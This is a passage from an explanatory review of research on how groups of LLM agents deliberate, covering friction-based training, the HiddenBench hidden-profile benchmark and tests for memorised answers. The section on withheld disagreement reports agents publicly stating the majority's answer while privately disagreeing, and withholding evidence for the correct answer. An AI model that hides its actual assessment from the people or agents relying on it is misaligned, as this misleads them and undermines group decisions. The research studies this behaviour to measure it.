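Here ΔR measures how much training has increased the model's preference for the better intervention when given a description of the disagreement. ΔR′ measures the same thing without the description, and β sets how large the combined preference should become. Including both terms is meant to teach the model which disagreements matter as well as how to respond to them. This approach looks for contradictory beliefs, so it might overlook a group like Priya's at turn 1, when everyone agrees on the wrong cards.

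On card-puzzle conversations, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred FAAF's interventions to those of a model trained only by imitation in 75.7 per cent of comparisons. The figure for DPO, a standard way to train on preference pairs, was 70.8 per cent. But GPT-4o had also produced the training data, and no group responded to the interventions.

### How training affected simulated groups

*Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate* supplied the missing responses by placing the trained models in groups whose other members were played by copies of GPT-4o-mini. Each model took part in 50 ten-turn conversations about the card puzzle. In a second version, Nath and colleagues told the group members to acknowledge each intervention but not act on it. They argue that standard training methods assume an action will have its intended effect, but that conversation partners may reinterpret or ignore it.

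| Training method | Right answers | Gain | Members who changed their minds per turn | Right answers with resistant partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating single interventions | 35.5% | 0.24 | 26% | 28.3% |
| Imitating whole conversations | 36.9% | 0.24 | 27% | 47.4% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 40.9% | 0.18 | 32% | 38.2% |
| Learning from pairs (IPO) | 35.2% | 0.25 | 29% | 39.1% |
| Learning from pairs (DPO) | 41.8% | 0.24 | 26% | 42.8% |
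| Learning from pairs (FAAF) | 48.5% | 0.26 | 27% | 52.6% |

Groups with the PPO model changed their minds most often but gained least, so persuading people to reconsider does not guarantee a large gain. FAAF produced the highest number of correct answers in both versions, though its lead in gain was small.

The ranking is less certain than the reported standard errors of about 1 percentage point suggest. With 50 conversations that each end in a right or wrong answer, the standard error would be about 7 points. Nath and colleagues probably treated many observations from the same conversation as independent. The main results also include no groups without an intervening model, so they compare ways of training that model but do not show that friction is better than leaving the group alone.

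In another task, three partners worked out the weights of coloured blocks. Groups with the DPO model ended with more shared claims than groups with FAAF (5.7 versus 5.1), but on average 16.6 per cent of those claims were wrong, compared with 7.1 per cent for FAAF. An evaluator who counted only shared claims would have ranked the less accurate groups higher.

Nath and colleagues have not yet tested their method with people, and they warn that too much friction could halt a conversation. But *From Propositional to Perceptual Asymmetry* (2026) points out that an agent that confirms apparent agreement without checking it can create false common ground. The paper also notes that FAAF was developed for tasks in which everyone sees the same things.

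### Pooling facts that only one member knows

In a hidden-profile task, group members know different things, and the facts they all know point to the wrong answer. Psychologists have used these tasks since 1985 to study why groups neglect what only one member knows. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 hidden-profile tasks.

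In one task, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which has shelter and volunteers. North Hill looks worse, because a mudslide has blocked its walking trails. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't:

- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
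- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together imply that the bridge will flood, and the last two suggest that the tunnel is blocked. North Hill is the right choice because its driveway is still open. Nobody has told the agents that their information differs, so an agent may not realise that the others don't know its fact.

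The evaluator measures how often members choose correctly before discussion, after discussion, and when given all the facts from the start. The share of the possible gain that the group achieves is

(after − before) / (all facts − before)

| Groups, on three tasks | Before | After | All facts | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% | 54% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% | 31% |

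GPT-4.1 was better than people at using all the facts but worse at bringing them out in discussion. Across all 65 tasks, groups drawn from 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were right 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single models given every fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1 per cent.

To find out whether the models failed to share facts or failed to combine them, Li and colleagues made every agent reveal all its information in the first round. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 per cent, so it could combine the facts once they were shared. A less drastic procedure raised accuracy to 80.0 per cent without the agents being told that their information differed. Each agent shared one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong, then summarised the evidence before voting.

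Disagreement alone was less reliable. When Li and colleagues told one of the four agents to take an adversarial stance, accuracy on three tasks rose from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent for GPT-4.1 but fell from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been coordinating well without a dissenter. Scores also depend heavily on the tasks used. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 55.0 per cent over the whole benchmark but only 17.3 per cent on the 18 tasks, so evaluators should compare methods only on the same tasks.

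More recent work confirms that how a discussion is run can change the results. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller to decide when an agent should challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply evidence. Across 12 models, the controller led to higher accuracy on HiddenBench-style tasks than fixed turn-taking or free discussion, and sometimes higher than giving every agent all the facts. Questions from IoA-Prober also raised HiddenBench scores.

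### When agents withhold disagreement

Groups of agents can also fail to correct a mistake because those who disagree don't speak up. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in August and September 2026. They compared what each agent told the group with what it answered when told nobody would see its reply.

Let *c* be the rate at which agents who disagree with the majority state the majority's answer anyway, and *a* the rate at which those agents also adopt it in private. Let γ be the rate at which visible disagreement leads agents from wrong answers to right ones, minus the rate at which it does the reverse. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, a small correct minority grows only if

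(1 − *c*)γ > *ca*, or equivalently *c* < γ / (γ + *a*)

If γ is 0.3 and *a* is 0.2, the group can recover as long as agents withhold disagreement less than 60 per cent of the time. If *a* rises to 0.6, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

Discussion helped less on HiddenBench and a medical benchmark as withholding rose relative to this limit, but there was no clear relation on MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. To test cause and effect, the researchers also controlled how often agents withheld disagreement. The gain from discussion nearly disappeared when agents always withheld it. Preventing withholding increased the gain for only one of four models, GPT-4o-mini, because the others already gave much the same answers in public and in private.

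On a hidden-profile task the researchers designed, models that reason before answering gained more from discussion when their reasoning was switched off. With reasoning on, they more often adopted the majority's answer in private. They also tended to share evidence for their own choice and withhold evidence for the correct one.

The word "withholding" may be too strong for what Mansuri and colleagues counted. They compared an agent's private answer from the previous round with its public answer in the current one, so an agent that changed its mind because of a new clue would count as withholding disagreement and adopting the majority view, just like one that gave in to pressure. The researchers also caution that a private answer may not reveal what a model believes.

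### Right answers without shared reasoning

A group can give the right answer even though its members share false information. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted misleading facts in groups of agents working on medical and disaster-response questions. On average, the groups answered 64.7 per cent of the questions correctly but scored 43.1 per cent for reconstructing the facts. They identified the agent with misleading evidence 14.3 per cent of the time. These scores measure different things, so the gaps are hard to interpret. But when models used the flawed records to write broader clinical plans, 43 per cent of the plans were inconsistent with those based on the correct facts.

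A right answer may also come from memory. Shao had copies of DeepSeek's V4 Flash discuss the puzzle, starting from the initial answers of the people in the 100 DeliData groups. With reasoning switched on, 84.0 per cent of the groups agreed on the right answer. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. Only 24.7 per cent of the groups then agreed on the right answer, and 74.0 per cent agreed on a wrong one. The new version was less natural, which may explain some of the drop, but familiarity with the famous puzzle probably explains some of it too.

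To find out how much the discussion contributed, Shao stopped the agents from seeing each other's messages. With reasoning on, 91 per cent of the groups still ended with identical answers, so most of their agreement did not depend on talking. With reasoning off, agreement rose from 31 per cent without messages to 87 per cent with them. Agreement on the right answer roughly doubled, but agreement on a wrong answer rose from 4.7 to 32.0 per cent of groups.

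Evaluators can use the same control with people by asking some of them to reconsider alone while others discuss. They can also give each member a new puzzle afterwards, much as Roschelle and Teasley looked at whether Gary and Sam could use what they had learned in later problems. Someone who only copied "A and 7" should find the new puzzle hard. Asking members to explain their answers also helps, but people can invent a good reason after the fact.

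### Questions with no known answer

Measuring gain, useful interventions and the share of possible gain requires a known right answer. There is no such answer when a group is deciding whether a company should use AI to hire people, but an evaluator can still measure how much opinions change and whether new evidence comes up.

Babu and colleagues' controller uses several measures of this kind. At each turn, the agents report how likely they think each option is. The controller calculates how uncertain they are on average and how far each agent differs from that average. A program also gives the latest message a score *G* from 0 to 1 for how much new, relevant evidence it adds. If *p* is the group's average confidence in its leading option, then

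premature consensus = *p*(1 − *G*)

as long as the discussion is at an early stage, *p* is above 0.7 and *G* is below 0.3. Otherwise the score is 0. If Priya's group were 90 per cent confident in A and 4 at turn 1, after a message that added no evidence, its score would be 0.9. The measure can therefore raise a warning without knowing the answer. But a group that was equally confident in A and 7 would get the same score, so a high score is a reason to examine the discussion more closely, and not proof of a mistake.

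Babu and colleagues tested their method on tasks that have right answers, and a measure that works on those may work differently on open questions. In Shao's study, simulated groups agreed too often on the card puzzle. When Shao used the same method to simulate a classroom discussion about the ethics of AI-assisted hiring, the agents stuck to their starting opinions more than the students did. The classroom result is tentative because it is based on only five groups and 20 students.
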